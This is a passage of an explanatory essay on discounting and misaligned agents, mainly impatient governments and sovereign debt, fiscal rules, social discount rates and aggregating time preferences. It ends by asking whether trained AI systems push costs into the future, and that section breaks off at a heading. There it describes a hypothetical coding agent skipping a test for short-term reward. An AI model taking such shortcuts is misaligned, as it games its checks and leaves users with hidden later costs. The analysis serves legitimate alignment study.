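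Stein gives the example of Analog Devices, a semiconductor company that financed young technology firms through a subsidiary. Their losses did not appear in its income statement until 1985, when a change in accounting standards forced the company to report them. Its yearly investment in these firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, although its own research spending kept growing. One company is weak evidence, and the investments may have fallen for other reasons, but the new accounting rules are unlikely to have made its managers less patient.

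## What happens when an impatient government borrows for patient citizens?

When a government borrows abroad, it decides how much to spend now, and its citizens live with the debt for decades. Here the government is the agent and the citizens' welfare is the world utility. Most of the models below treat the citizens as a single household that values the same spending as the government but has a higher discount factor.

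### Why governments may act impatiently

A party that values public spending mainly when it does the spending has a reason to spend early, because it may lose the next election. Suppose a party has a 60% chance of being in office in any later year, and values its rival's spending half as much as its own. A unit of spending next year is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 to the party, before any ordinary discounting. In general, the weight is

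p + (1 − p)q

where p is the chance of holding office and q is the value of the rival's spending relative to the party's own. The party would give later spending full weight if it were certain to stay in office or if it agreed with its rival about what to buy.

*A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1990) models two parties that disagree about how to divide spending between two public goods. Governments in the model run up more debt than a social planner would. They borrow more when the parties disagree more and when the current government is less likely to win re-election. Borrowing also gives a government some control over its successor, which will have less money to spend on things the current government doesn't want.

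The shape of the discounting depends on whether a party that loses office can return. If it never returns and doesn't value its rival's spending, its weights shrink by the same proportion every year, like those of the plant manager who may leave. If it has the same 60% chance of holding office each year, the weight on every later year is multiplied by the same extra factor of 0.8, which is present bias. The party would then like to borrow this year and start saving next year, but whoever is in office next year will want to borrow again.

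Governments can run budget deficits for reasons other than impatience. *The Political Economy of Budget Deficits* (Alesina and Perotti, 1995) sorts the political explanations into six groups, only one of which treats debt as a way for a government to influence its successor. Another group concerns geographically dispersed interests. If a region gets the whole benefit of a local project but pays only a small share of the cost, its representatives will ask for too many projects, however patient they are.

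### Debt that the government always repays

In *On the Welfare Losses from External Sovereign Borrowing*, Aguiar, Amador and Fourakis (2020) ask when citizens would be better off if their government could not borrow abroad. They start with a country whose income is constant. Its government never defaults and can borrow at 4% until its debt reaches a quarter of yearly income. A government with a discount rate above 4% borrows up to that limit and then pays interest on the debt forever.

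In the model, a government with an annual discount factor of 0.82, which is typical of this literature, starts by spending 121% of the country's income. Spending then falls for about two and a half years to 99%, where it stays. The other 1% pays the interest on the debt, and it is also the most that even perfectly patient citizens could lose. For citizens with the same discount rate as the lenders, the loss is equivalent to only about 0.12% of consumption.

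Citizens who are slightly less patient than the lenders want the government to be able to borrow, because they cannot borrow abroad themselves and its loan is their only access to cheap credit. Even if the government's annual discount factor is as low as 0.45, citizens with a factor below 0.95 prefer its borrowing to none, though they might want it to borrow more slowly. With a government factor of 0.82 and a citizens' factor of 0.90, access to credit is worth more than 1% of consumption to the citizens.

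So whether these citizens gain depends more on how their discount rate compares with the interest rate than on how it compares with the government's. The debt limit and the certainty of repayment help keep the losses small.

### When the government can default

Aguiar and colleagues then use three models in which income fluctuates and the government can default, adapted from Aguiar and Gopinath (2006), Arellano (2008), and Chatterjee and Eyigungor (2012). After a default, the country produces less and cannot borrow for a while. Lenders anticipate the risk of default and charge enough interest to break even on average. All three models use an income process based on Argentina's.

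The table converts the quarterly discount factors in these models to annual ones. The loss is the share of consumption that citizens with the lenders' discount rate would give up to stop the government from borrowing.

| Model | Government's annual factor | Average debt as a share of yearly income | Share of time in default | Citizens' loss | Citizens prefer no foreign credit if their annual factor is above |
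|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguiar and Gopinath | 0.41 | 6% | 0.7% | 0.05% | close to 0.96 |
| Arellano | 0.82 | 1% | 2.5% | 0.05% | 0.88 |
| Chatterjee and Eyigungor | 0.83 | 20% | 27% | 1.1% | 0.90 |

In the Aguiar–Gopinath model, the most impatient government does little harm. It rarely defaults, and the citizens' loss is almost exactly what the simple model without default predicts.

In Arellano's model, a default in a bad year barely reduces output. Output during a default cannot exceed about 97% of its average, which makes no difference if output is already below that level. The government therefore defaults more often, but the defaults hardly hurt citizens, who lose mainly because lenders offer better terms in good years, so the government borrows more then and its spending swings more than income does. The loss is still small, although it is nearer 0.2% than 0.05% according to the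 article's introduction.

In Chatterjee and Eyigungor's model, bonds last five years on average. A country that defaults has a 3.85% chance each quarter of returning to the bond market, so its exclusion lasts six and a half years on average. Its output is 4.7% lower during that time. Because it spends 27% of the time in default, it loses about 1.3% of its output on average over all periods.

These default costs account for nearly all of the citizens' loss in that model. Citizens with the lenders' discount rate would give up about 1% of consumption to avoid them, while the government would give up only 0.38%. The government gives the same defaults less weight because they come after the borrowed money is spent.

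The case for cutting off credit is therefore strongest where defaults are frequent and expensive. Economists cannot observe default costs directly, and Aguiar and colleagues note that modellers usually infer them by choosing values that make the model match other features of the data. The largest loss in the table depends on these estimates, which are the least certain of the inputs. The models also leave out investment, even though a loan that pays for a productive power plant could benefit patient citizens.

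Citizens have a stronger objection to borrowing if they dislike risk more than their government does, perhaps because a default would push them close to subsistence. Aguiar (2023), in *The Costs and Consequences of Sovereign Borrowing*, extends the calculation to such citizens and finds that, with the discount rates and risk aversion economists usually assume for households, they would prefer that their government could not borrow abroad.

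### Why the government itself may gain nothing

*Sovereign Debt Ratchets and Welfare Destruction* (DeMarzo, He and Tourre, 2021) describes conditions under which an impatient government gains nothing from borrowing, even though borrowing lets it trade later income for money now. In the paper's example, the government discounts at 7%, lenders discount at 5%, and income grows by 2% a year on average. If the government never borrows, each dollar of current yearly income, with its expected growth, is worth $20 to it. If it could sell all its future income at the lenders' valuation, it would get $33.30. With unlimited opportunities to issue bonds, it ends up with $20, the same as if it had never borrowed.

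The government cannot promise to stop borrowing. Each new bond makes default more likely and so lowers the value of the bonds already sold. Lenders expect the government to keep issuing bonds, so they pay less from the start.

Suppose the government can sell bonds once every h years. At the next sale, it could offset an extra bond by selling one fewer at the market price, so from then on the extra bond costs the government exactly what it is worth to lenders. The government therefore benefits from its greater impatience only until the next sale, a gain of about 2% × h of the bond's price. This gain disappears completely as h approaches zero.

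The number of bonds the government sells each time is also roughly proportional to h, because selling more at once would lower the price. The gain from each sale is therefore proportional to h². Halving h cuts the gain from each sale to a quarter and doubles the number of sales, so the total gain halves, and it approaches zero as h does.

DeMarzo and colleagues compare this to the economist Ronald Coase's conjecture about a monopolist selling a durable good. Customers who expect the price to fall won't pay a high price today, so the monopolist competes with its own future sales.

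Citizens who are more patient than the government are worse off than if it had never borrowed. Each extra bond brings in money now and has to be repaid later, and at the government's discount rate the gain exactly equals the cost. More patient citizens give the later repayment more weight, so for them every bond is a net loss.

This is true even of citizens whose discount rate is above the lenders' rate. Such citizens gained from borrowing in the model where the government always repaid, because certain repayment and a fixed debt limit let the government keep some of the benefit of cheap credit, and these citizens shared in it. In DeMarzo and colleagues' model, default costs use up the whole benefit, so nothing is left to compensate citizens for the later costs, which they weigh more heavily than the government does.

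The result holds only if the government is indifferent to risk and can sell bonds at any moment. Some of the gains remain if the government cares about smooth spending or can issue bonds only at intervals. Real governments probably fall between these cases, so losing all the gains is best seen as an extreme case. Bond maturity does not affect the government's welfare in this model, but it can affect the citizens.

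### Borrowing, growth and volatility

Aguiar studied borrowing by developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2004. In a sample of 52 countries, average foreign public debt rose from less than 20% of GDP to between 50% and 60% around the turn of the millennium. Countries whose governments built up foreign reserves tended to grow faster than those whose governments took on debt, and heavier borrowers had lower investment rates and less steady spending. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if governments borrowed mainly to invest and to get through bad years.

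Private capital flowed towards the faster-growing countries, as standard theory predicts. To explain the contrast, Aguiar uses a model in which governments borrow because they may lose office. A heavily indebted government is tempted to tax or seize private capital, and investors who expect this to happen stay away.

Borrowers also had more volatile growth and even more volatile government spending. There was no sign that debt had made private consumption steadier relative to income.

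These correlations do not establish that debt caused slow growth. Weak political institutions might lead to both heavy borrowing and low investment. Slow growth also raises the measure of borrowing, because if two countries borrow the same amount, the one whose GDP grows more slowly ends up with a higher ratio of debt to GDP. Aguiar acknowledges that he has no outside event that changed countries' debts without changing anything else, and relies on theory to separate cause from effect.

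Governments could also borrow because of volatility, such as wars or natural disasters. Aguiar replies that over more than thirty years, a government that keeps suffering such shocks should learn to expect them and build up savings. This is a reasonable argument that many governments were impatient or badly run, but a particular country may still have borrowed because of bad luck.

The relation between public borrowing and growth reversed after 2004. In *The Poisoned Chalice of Debt* (2024), Aguiar reports that countries that reduced their debts more grew more slowly from 2004 to 2022. Some of these reductions came from debt forgiveness or default, as in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Argentina, and he suggests that low debt after a default differs from low debt in a country that never borrowed much. The data also exclude bonds issued in domestic markets, which foreigners increasingly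 bought. Even so, a relation that reverses between periods only weakly supports a general claim that borrowing slows growth.

### When credit makes a selfish government tax less

Credit can also give a short-sighted government a reason to care about the future. Acharya, Rajan and Shim (2022), in *Sovereign Debt and Economic Growth when Government is Myopic and Self-interested*, model a government that holds office for one period and wants only to maximize its own spending, which does not benefit its citizens. If it cannot borrow, it taxes private production at the rate that raises the most revenue.

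A government that can borrow can also spend what lenders advance, which depends on how much they expect the next government to be able and willing to repay. A richer economy next period can therefore mean a larger loan today. The government cares about the future economy because it can sell a claim on it, much as a departing manager with shares to sell would want the plant's machines in good condition.

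A tax cut can cost such a government very little. In one of Acharya and colleagues' numerical examples, an investment of k produces 3k^0.65 and the interest rate is 1%, so a tax rate of 35% raises the most revenue. Cutting the rate to 30% lowers revenue by only 1.6%, but raises investment by 24% and output by 15%. A small increase in how much the government can borrow is enough to make up for the lost revenue.

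In a country where households save a lot, they carry much of this extra income into the next period, and lenders respond by lending more. The government then taxes less than it would without credit, and households consume more in the long run.

In a poor country where households save little, credit can have the opposite effect. Default does more damage when citizens hold many of their government's bonds, so lenders trust such a government more. The government taxes private production heavily, which pushes households to put their savings into its untaxed bonds. It can then borrow more, but the next government inherits a poorer economy and the same reason to tax heavily. The country may stay in this "growth trap", with households consuming less than if their government had never been able to borrow.

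The model has no uncertainty, so no government ever defaults. It therefore omits the cost of default, which causes most of the harm in Chatterjee and Eyigungor's model. The no-default model shows that credit can lengthen a selfish government's horizon, but not whether that benefit would outweigh the cost of actual defaults.

### Why a cap on borrowing can be the best rule

Banning foreign credit prevents a government from overborrowing, but also from borrowing after an earthquake. If citizens could see how urgent each need was, they could set the right amount of borrowing every year. But the government often knows more about the urgency than they do, and an impatient government has a reason to exaggerate it.

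Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) analyse this problem in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*. For a simple version, suppose a country has an income of 100 in each of two years and can borrow without interest. The urgency of spending in the first year is θ, which only the government observes, and every value between 0.5 and 1.5 is equally likely. With spending of c₁ and c₂ in the two years,

- the citizens' utility is θ ln c₁ + ln c₂
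- the government's utility is θ ln c₁ + 0.8 ln c₂

The 0.8 could come from the 60% chance of holding office in the earlier example. With only two years, steep discounting and present bias have the same effect.

The citizens want first-year spending of 200θ/(θ + 1), but the government chooses 200θ/(θ + 0.8). In an ordinary year (θ = 1), the citizens want 100 and the government spends 111. In an emergency (θ = 1.5), the citizens want 120 and the government spends 130.

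Since the government overspends at every level of need, a cap slightly below 130 can only help. A lower cap restrains the government more often, but sometimes leaves it with too little for a real emergency. The best cap is the amount that is right on average for the needs at which it binds. If it starts to bind at a need of θ*, this condition is

average need above θ* = θ*/0.8

The solution is θ* = 1, which corresponds to a cap of 111.1. The average need above 1 is 1.25, and at that need the citizens would also choose to spend 111.1.

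The table compares this cap with other rules. Each loss is measured against what the citizens would choose if they could observe the need, as a share of spending in both years.

| Rule for first-year spending | Citizens' average loss |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.61% |
| At most 111.1 | 0.36% |
| At most 100 (no borrowing) | 0.63% |
| Exactly 100 | 1.09% |

A ban on borrowing is about as bad as no limit here, whereas a cap that allows some borrowing removes about 40% of the loss. Aguiar and colleagues compare only unrestricted borrowing with a ban. The citizens in their models who prefer the ban might well prefer a moderate cap to both.

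More complicated rules would not improve on the cap in this example. Without penalties or payments, any rule amounts to a list of spending levels that the government may choose from. Removing low levels from the list only makes it spend more. Removing some in the middle makes it spend less at some needs and more at others. Amador, Werning and Angeletos prove that a simple cap is the best rule if

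F(θ) + θ(1 − β)f(θ)

never falls as θ rises towards θ*. Here β is the government's weight on the future relative to the citizens', F(θ) is the probability that the need is no greater than θ, and f is the density of needs. The condition holds in the example because f is constant and F rises. It can fail if larger needs become rare very abruptly, and a rule with gaps may then do better.

The best cap depends on how impatient the government is. If its weight on the second year is 0.95, the best cap is 117.6 and binds only 14% of the time. If the weight is 0.5 or less, the best cap is 100 and binds at every level of need, so the government has no discretion. Whoever writes the rule therefore needs to know roughly how impatient the government is and how much its needs vary, but doesn't need to observe each need.

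### Difficulties with limits

A cap is harder to choose if an urgent need this year makes another more likely next year. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) finds that the best rule then depends on the country's history. Permission to overspend later can be used as a reward or a threat to influence what the government does today. The citizens may not want to honour the rule when that time comes, so they must be able to bind themselves as well as the government.

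A government can also break a rule. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (2022), Halac and Yared study rules enforced by penalties of limited size. Under a condition on the distribution of needs, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest available penalty for any breach. If penalties are weak and extreme needs are rare, a tighter limit that the government breaks in an extreme emergency, incurring the penalty, can be better than a limit loose enough for every case.

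The effect of a borrowing rule also depends on what it limits. DeMarzo and colleagues find that a ceiling on total debt helps only if it is tight enough to stop borrowing while debt is still fairly low, but that a limit on how fast the government can issue bonds always helps. They therefore suggest that international organizations pay more attention to the flow of new debt than to the level of total debt.

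In Acharya and colleagues' model, a binding debt ceiling hurts citizens where credit was giving the government a reason to tax less. In a growth trap, by contrast, a ceiling combined with debt relief can raise growth considerably. Modest relief alone does little because the government soon borrows the same amount again.

Even flaws in credit markets can crudely limit government borrowing. Lenders sometimes refuse to renew a government's debt only because they expect other lenders to refuse, and the government then has to default. An international lender that promised to step in could prevent such panics. When Aguiar added this lender to a model with a very impatient government, defaults fell from 1.9% to 1.4% a year, but average debt rose from 7% to 16% of income. Reasonably patient citizens preferred the panics to the lender, because fear of panics kept the government from borrowing as much.

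## Whose discount rate counts as the world's?

In the models of government borrowing, the citizens' discount factor could determine whether they wanted their government to have foreign credit. Economists and philosophers disagree about which discount factor a society should use.

It helps to separate welfare from goods. People who will be richer later will get less from an extra unit of consumption, which is a reason to discount goods even if everyone's welfare counts equally. Economists therefore use a formula with two terms:

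discount rate on goods ≈ pure rate + η × growth rate of consumption

The pure rate, which is the subject of the ethical dispute, is the discount on welfare itself. η is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1%. If consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 1, a society with a pure rate of zero should still discount goods at 2%. Someone who thinks all welfare counts equally can therefore discount a plant's profits, which are money rather than welfare.

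### The case against pure discounting

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from an impartial point of view, the date of a person's happiness does not affect its value, although uncertainty about the future may matter. Frank Ramsey agreed in the 1928 article that contains his conjecture about the thrifty and the improvident. He called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination.

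The economist Arthur Pigou gave a reason not to defer to people's impatience. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), he compared foresight to a faulty telescope that makes future pleasures look smaller than they are. Gabaix and Laibson model a modern version of this idea, in which agents value all periods equally but see distant ones less clearly. If impatience is a mistake, respecting people's wishes is no reason to copy it. But this argument covers only impatience that comes from poor foresight, and some people may simply want things sooner.

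Opponents of pure discounting can still accept a small rate to allow for the chance that nobody will be alive to benefit. A constant risk of 0.1% a year would justify a discount factor of 0.999.

But a factor that high can require enormous sacrifices. In the earlier example, income is 100 in every period, the interest rate is 1.01% and rewards are logarithmic. With a factor of 0.999, the best plan is to consume 10 in the first period and save the other 90. Consumption then grows by 0.9% per period and doesn't reach 100 until period 255. If each period is a generation, the earliest generations are the poorest and give up the most.

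Ramsey's defenders can answer that the problem is the logarithm, which corresponds to η = 1 and gives the poor too little protection. With η = 2, the first generation consumes 55 in the same calculation. That is far less extreme, but the first generation still has to give up almost half its income for richer descendants.

### The case for the rates people reveal

The opposing view is that a government should act on the preferences of its present citizens. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, attribute this view to the economists Otto Eckstein, Joe Bain and Stephen Marglin. On this view, future people matter to the extent that present citizens care about them, and a planner who gave them more weight would overrule the voters.

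Marglin argued in 1963 that governments need not copy the market's discount rate, because present citizens may want their government to be more patient than their own savings suggest. Suppose each of 100 people values a unit for future generations at a tenth of a unit for themselves, and each unit saved now gives those generations 2 units. Nobody would save alone, because they would give up 1 unit for a benefit they value at only 0.2. But if all 100 save together, each gives up 1 unit for a benefit they value at 20.

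The best-known clash over discount rates concerned climate change. As Feng and Ke recount, the 2007 Stern Review used a pure rate near zero and called for strong, immediate action, and William Nordhaus replied that this conclusion does not hold at a market rate. A harm of 100 that occurs a century from now has a present value of about 14 at a discount rate of 2% and 0.8 at 5%.

Market rates matter partly because they show what the money could earn elsewhere. If ordinary investments earn 5%, a climate project that earns 2% leaves future people with less than they would get if someone invested the same money for them. This argument is persuasive only if someone would actually make that investment and pass on the proceeds.

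A market rate also doesn't reveal the pure rate. If investments earn 5% and consumption grows by 2%, the formula gives a pure rate of 3% when η is 1 and 1% when η is 2. People not yet born cannot lend or borrow, so their preferences do not affect the market rate.

People's choices reveal widely different discount rates. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, cite a study by Warner and Pleeter that found personal discount rates between 0 and 70% a year. Some of this variation probably reflects limited credit or poor foresight. A person's own rate is most relevant when that person both receives the benefit and pays the cost, as with a loan, and less relevant when somebody else pays.

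### Averaging two discount factors

An obvious compromise is to give everyone's preferences equal weight. Suppose two people share one stream of rewards, such as the benefits from a dam that protects both their houses. One has a discount factor of 0.99 and the other 0.9. If world utility is the average of their utilities, its weight on period t is

(0.99ᵗ + 0.9ᵗ)/2

The table shows the factor by which this weight shrinks from each period to the next.

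| Period | Patient person's weight | Impatient person's weight | Average | Factor to the next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.945 |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.349 | 0.627 | 0.965 |
| 25 | 0.778 | 0.072 | 0.425 | 0.982 |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.005 | 0.305 | 0.989 |

The combined discount factor starts halfway between the two people's factors and rises towards 0.99. By period 25, the impatient person gives so little weight to what happens that the patient person accounts for 92% of the total weight.

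No exponential discounter can be fully aligned with this average, because no constant discount factor produces weights proportional to it. An agent with a factor of 0.96, for example, is more patient than the world about the near future and less patient about the distant future. It would choose 1 unit in period 1 over 0.95 units now, although the world would take the 0.95. It would also choose 0.97 units in period 25 over 1 unit in period 26, although the world would wait.

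An agent with a discount factor of 0.945 or less is never more patient than the average, because its weights fall at least as fast as the world's in every period. It can still wrongly accept gain-first changes and wrongly reject cost-first ones, but it won't make the opposite mistakes.

### Why a group can't have an ordinary discount factor

The average also makes a group look present-biased if the group resets to equal weights each day. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a household in which Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They choose between 10 units of utility for each of them today and 15 for each tomorrow. Taking the 10 gives a total of 20, while waiting gives 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are a day further away, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so the household prefers to wait. A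 day later it switches to taking the 10, although neither member's preference has changed.

A planner might try to avoid this by using a constant factor somewhere between the two, but may then reject a change that everyone wants. Suppose a project changes the shared rewards by +892, −1,890 and +1,000 in three successive periods. For the people with factors of 0.9 and 0.99, it is worth

- 892 − 0.9 × 1,890 + 0.81 × 1,000 = +1
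- 892 − 0.99 × 1,890 + 0.9801 × 1,000 = +1

A planner with a discount factor of 0.945 values it at −1.025. The impatient person likes the early gain and the patient person likes the late one, but for the planner the loss between them outweighs both gains combined.

Jackson and Yariv prove that this problem is general. A collective utility function with a constant discount factor can respect unanimous preferences only if that factor belongs to a member of the group. If no two members have the same factor, the function must represent one member's preferences alone. The proof needs at least three periods. With two, the average factor respects unanimity as long as everyone values each period's reward the same way.

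Majority voting doesn't make the person with the median factor decisive either. In another of Jackson and Yariv's examples, three voters with factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 compare a steady plan with two alternatives. Alternative A changes the steady rewards by +1, −6 and +6, and alternative B by +2, −6 and +3. The voters with factors of 0 and 1 prefer A to the steady plan, those with 0 and 0.5 prefer B to A, and those with 0.5 and 1 prefer the steady plan to B. Each plan therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one.

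They also asked laboratory subjects to choose for other people whose discount factors differed. Three quarters of these "social planners" showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent. Tokens of different colours stood for different periods, and each recipient's exchange rates imitated a discount factor. Nobody had to wait for anything, so the experiment tested how people combine others' preferences without involving the planners' own impatience.

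The theorem leaves more room than the word "inconsistent" suggests. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, uses a distinction made by the economist Yoram Halevy between three properties:

- Stationarity: postponing two options equally does not change how someone ranks them today.
- Time invariance: the ranking depends on how far away the options are, not on the calendar date.
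- Time consistency: the ranking of two options with fixed dates doesn't change as those dates approach.

Any two of these properties imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency includes stationarity, which an average of different discount factors lacks. A group that uses such an average must therefore choose between time invariance and time consistency. It stays consistent if it sets the weights in the average at the start and never resets them, so that after 25 periods the patient person still has 92% of the influence.

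### When people consume separately

The dam protects both people at the same time, so they cannot give the impatient one more protection early and the patient one more later, as they could with private consumption. Gollier and Zeckhauser study a group that divides its income efficiently, meaning no other division would make one person better off without making another worse off.

Suppose our two people each earn 100 in every period, have logarithmic rewards and can trade with each other. The impatient person, whose discount factor is 0.9, borrows from the patient one, and both gain by their own standards.

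| Period | Impatient person consumes | Patient person consumes | Group's factor to the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 182 | 18 | 0.908 |
| 10 | 159 | 41 | 0.919 |
| 25 | 96 | 104 | 0.947 |
| 50 | 16 | 184 | 0.983 |

A planner who weighted both people equally and applied the same discount factor to both would split each period's income equally. But each person prefers the plan they reached by trading, so an impatient person's early consumption is not, by itself, evidence of misalignment. Ramsey might still worry that this person would have to live on 16 in period 50.

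The group has no constant discount factor here either. Gollier and Zeckhauser show that the group's discount rate is an average of the members' rates, weighted by their tolerance for fluctuations in consumption. With logarithmic rewards, a person's tolerance equals their consumption, so the impatient person has most of the influence at first and the patient person has most later. The rate of a member who cannot tolerate any fluctuation has no influence, because only the others are willing to move consumption between periods.

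Economists usually assume that people become more tolerant of fluctuations as they consume more, and in that case the group's rate falls over time. If tolerance does not depend on consumption, the weights and the group's rate stay constant. If tolerance falls as consumption rises, the group's rate rises over time.

### Combining objectives in one reward

A designer who wants one program to serve several people or purposes faces the same difficulty. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, starts with someone who must choose each day between work and play. A day's play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5. A day's work is worth 0.3 and has a factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives

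- play every day: 1.00
- work every day: 3.00
- play once, then work every day: 3.20
- play twice, then work every day: 3.18

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But a person who repeats the calculation each day will always put off work until the next day, so they will play every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action. In this example the state never changes, so a program with such a reward has no reason to work tomorrow if it plays today. Pitis asks whether any Markovian reward could combine objectives with different discount factors, and requires the combination to satisfy four axioms:

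1. Rational choice under uncertainty. Preferences follow the standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, so the program ranks gambles by their expected utility.
2. Dynamic consistency. The program ranks tomorrow's plans today in the same order as it will tomorrow.
3. Pareto indifference. If every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the combination.
4. Two technical conditions. The method must work for any set of objectives, and each objective must be able to affect the result.

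The first and third axioms imply that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, as the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The first and second axioms imply that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus a discounted value for what follows. These two requirements conflict when the discount factors differ.

To see why, suppose the program takes an action and can then follow either of two plans. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the differences between the plans' values for objectives 1 and 2, measured after the action. The immediate reward is the same under both plans, so it cancels out. With weights w₁ and w₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, the weighted sum implies that the plans differ today by

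w₁γ₁Δ₁ + w₂γ₂Δ₂

If the combined objective has its own discount factor γ, the difference must also equal

γ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂)

If two plans are equally good under objective 2 but not under objective 1, then Δ₂ = 0, and the two expressions are equal only if γ = γ₁. If the plans instead differ only under objective 2, the same reasoning gives γ = γ₂. Both can be true only if the two objectives have the same discount factor. Pitis constructs the required plans by randomizing between other plans until the two are equally good under one objective.

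The proof uses the same weights w₁ and w₂ before and after the action. Pitis's solution is to let them depend on history. After each period, the program multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor and divides by the common factor γ:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ × γᵢ/γ

The two expressions for the difference are then the same. In the example with γ = 1, one day of play lowers the weight of play to 0.5 and the weight of work to 0.9. On the second day, playing once more and then working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, while working every day is worth 2.70, so the person starts work as planned.

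The program needs to store only one extra number per objective, rather than its whole history. If the discount factors are constant, these numbers depend only on how much time has passed. For two equally weighted objectives with factors of 0.99 and 0.9, the scheme reproduces the average in the earlier table. Alcalá derives the same rule from an economic model in which people pool their capital and save efficiently.

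The axioms do not determine the common factor γ. Pitis suggests setting it to the highest individual factor or choosing it so that the weights always add up to 1, but considers the choice an open ethical question. Pitis notes that the impossibility would disappear if there were an "objective" time preference that all the objectives had to use. Ramsey's argument would provide such a preference.

Consistency is ethically problematic because it lets the people who set the initial weights control the future. The worker in the example gets one day of play and never another, even if later selves would give play and work equal weight again. Pitis proposes "historical discounting", which mixes the inherited weights with fresh ones in each period. The share of inherited weights, η̂, can range from 1, where the first period's weights apply forever, to 0, where each period uses only its own.

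In a numerical example, the person gradually comes to value an occasional day of play, at most once every ten days. With η̂ = 1, they play once and work forever, which is worth 3.200 judged by the first day's preferences. With η̂ = 0.9, they play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day, which is worth 3.105 by the same measure. With η̂ = 0, they play for the first five days before settling into the same pattern, which is worth 2.635. A small departure from strict consistency gives later selves what they want and lowers the value to the first self by about 3%. This is one constructed case, and the reduction could be larger if early and late preferences differed more.

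### Counting future generations

The averages so far include only people who are present at the start. Feng and Ke show that adding later generations can give society a constant discount factor again. In their model, each person lives for one period and cares only about that period and later ones. Each person's child has the same tastes and discounts in the same way, but starts one period later.

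In a family whose members all have a discount factor of 0.9, a planner who counts only the first generation gives the next period a weight of 0.9. If the planner also gives the second generation's utility a weight of 0.09, the next period's weight rises to 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, because the second generation gives its own period full weight. If the planner gives the generation that starts t periods after the first a weight of 0.09 × 0.99ᵗ⁻¹, the planner's discount factor is a constant 0.99, although nobody in the family is that patient.

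Counting more generations also weakens the unanimity requirement. Both members of the first generation wanted the project that changed rewards by +892, −1,890 and +1,000. Their children would object because they would be born after the gain of 892 but in time for the loss of 1,890. A planner with a discount factor of 0.945 who rejects the project therefore no longer overrules everyone.

How patient the planner must be depends on whether people value each period's outcomes in the same way. Feng and Ke require the planner to use a constant discount factor, give every person in every generation some weight, and follow any preference they all share. If people discount exponentially, get the same utility from each period's outcomes, and face a finite future, the planner's factor only has to be above the lowest individual factor, which is 0.9 for our two people.

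If people's utilities within a period differ enough that none is a weighted sum of the others, the planner's discount factor must be above the highest individual factor. Suppose one person cares only about forests and has a factor of 0.99, while another cares only about roads and has a factor of 0.9. If the planner gives forests a weight of λ in today's utility and has a constant discount factor γ_W, it must give them a weight of γ_W λ in the next period. The forest lover contributes 0.99λ to that weight and the forest lover's child adds a positive amount, so γ_W must be above 0.99. The road lover's descendants add nothing to the weight on forests, because they don't care about them.

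With an infinite future, the planner must be more patient than the most patient person, even if everyone has the same utility within a period. Feng and Ke conclude that a social discount rate near zero is justifiable. But their theorem sets only a minimum for the discount factor. If the most patient person has a factor of 0.97, a planner with a factor of 0.975 (a rate of 2.6%) also meets all of Feng and Ke's conditions. A higher factor gives later generations more weight, and the theorem does not determine how much they deserve.

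Marglin could reject the premise that a government must count people who do not yet exist. Feng and Ke answer that a planner who follows only the present generation would have to let that generation destroy the environment if all its members were selfish enough. Farhi and Werning (2007), in *Inequality and Social Discounting*, model families whose changing tastes the planner cannot observe. They find that if the planner counts only the first generation, the efficient plan makes inequality grow without limit and drives everyone's consumption towards zero.

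Another objection is that if parents already care about their children, adding the children's own utility counts the children's welfare twice. Feng and Ke mention that some economists would therefore leave altruism out of the planner's sum. In Feng and Ke's model, each person lives for only one period, so leaving out altruism would remove all of a person's concern for later periods. The discount factor would then depend only on the weights the planner gives to successive generations, and a planner who thought date of birth irrelevant would not discount welfare at all.

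## Do trained AI systems push costs into the future?

A developer who knows how patient an AI system should be can still end up with a less patient one. A reinforcement-learning program learns from episodes, each a single attempt at a task from start to finish. Training can underweight later costs in three ways:

- **Low training factor:** the developer trains with a lower discount factor than the one people will use to judge the result.
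- **Early end:** the episode ends before the costs arrive, so they get no weight, even if nothing within the episode is discounted.
- **Hard-to-trace costs:** the costs arrive in time and with the right weight, but the program cannot easily tell which action caused them.

Suppose a coding agent can skip a test and, as with the manager's skipped service, gain 1 now but lose 2 ten turns later. Skipping the test is a net loss of 0.81 at a discount factor of 0.99 and a net gain of 0.30 at 0.9. If the episode ends after five turns, the later loss isn't counted, so skipping looks like a gain of 1 at any discount factor.

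With the right discount factor and a long enough episode, the training reward falls by 0.81 on average, but many other things affect it too. If total reward varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 10, it takes about 1,200 episodes with the test and 1,200 without for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error.

This last kind of error can lead an agent to avoid a harmless shortcut as well as to take a harmful one, and more training reduces it. But a low discount factor or an early end to the episode favours shortcuts however long training continues.

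### How developers train language-model agents

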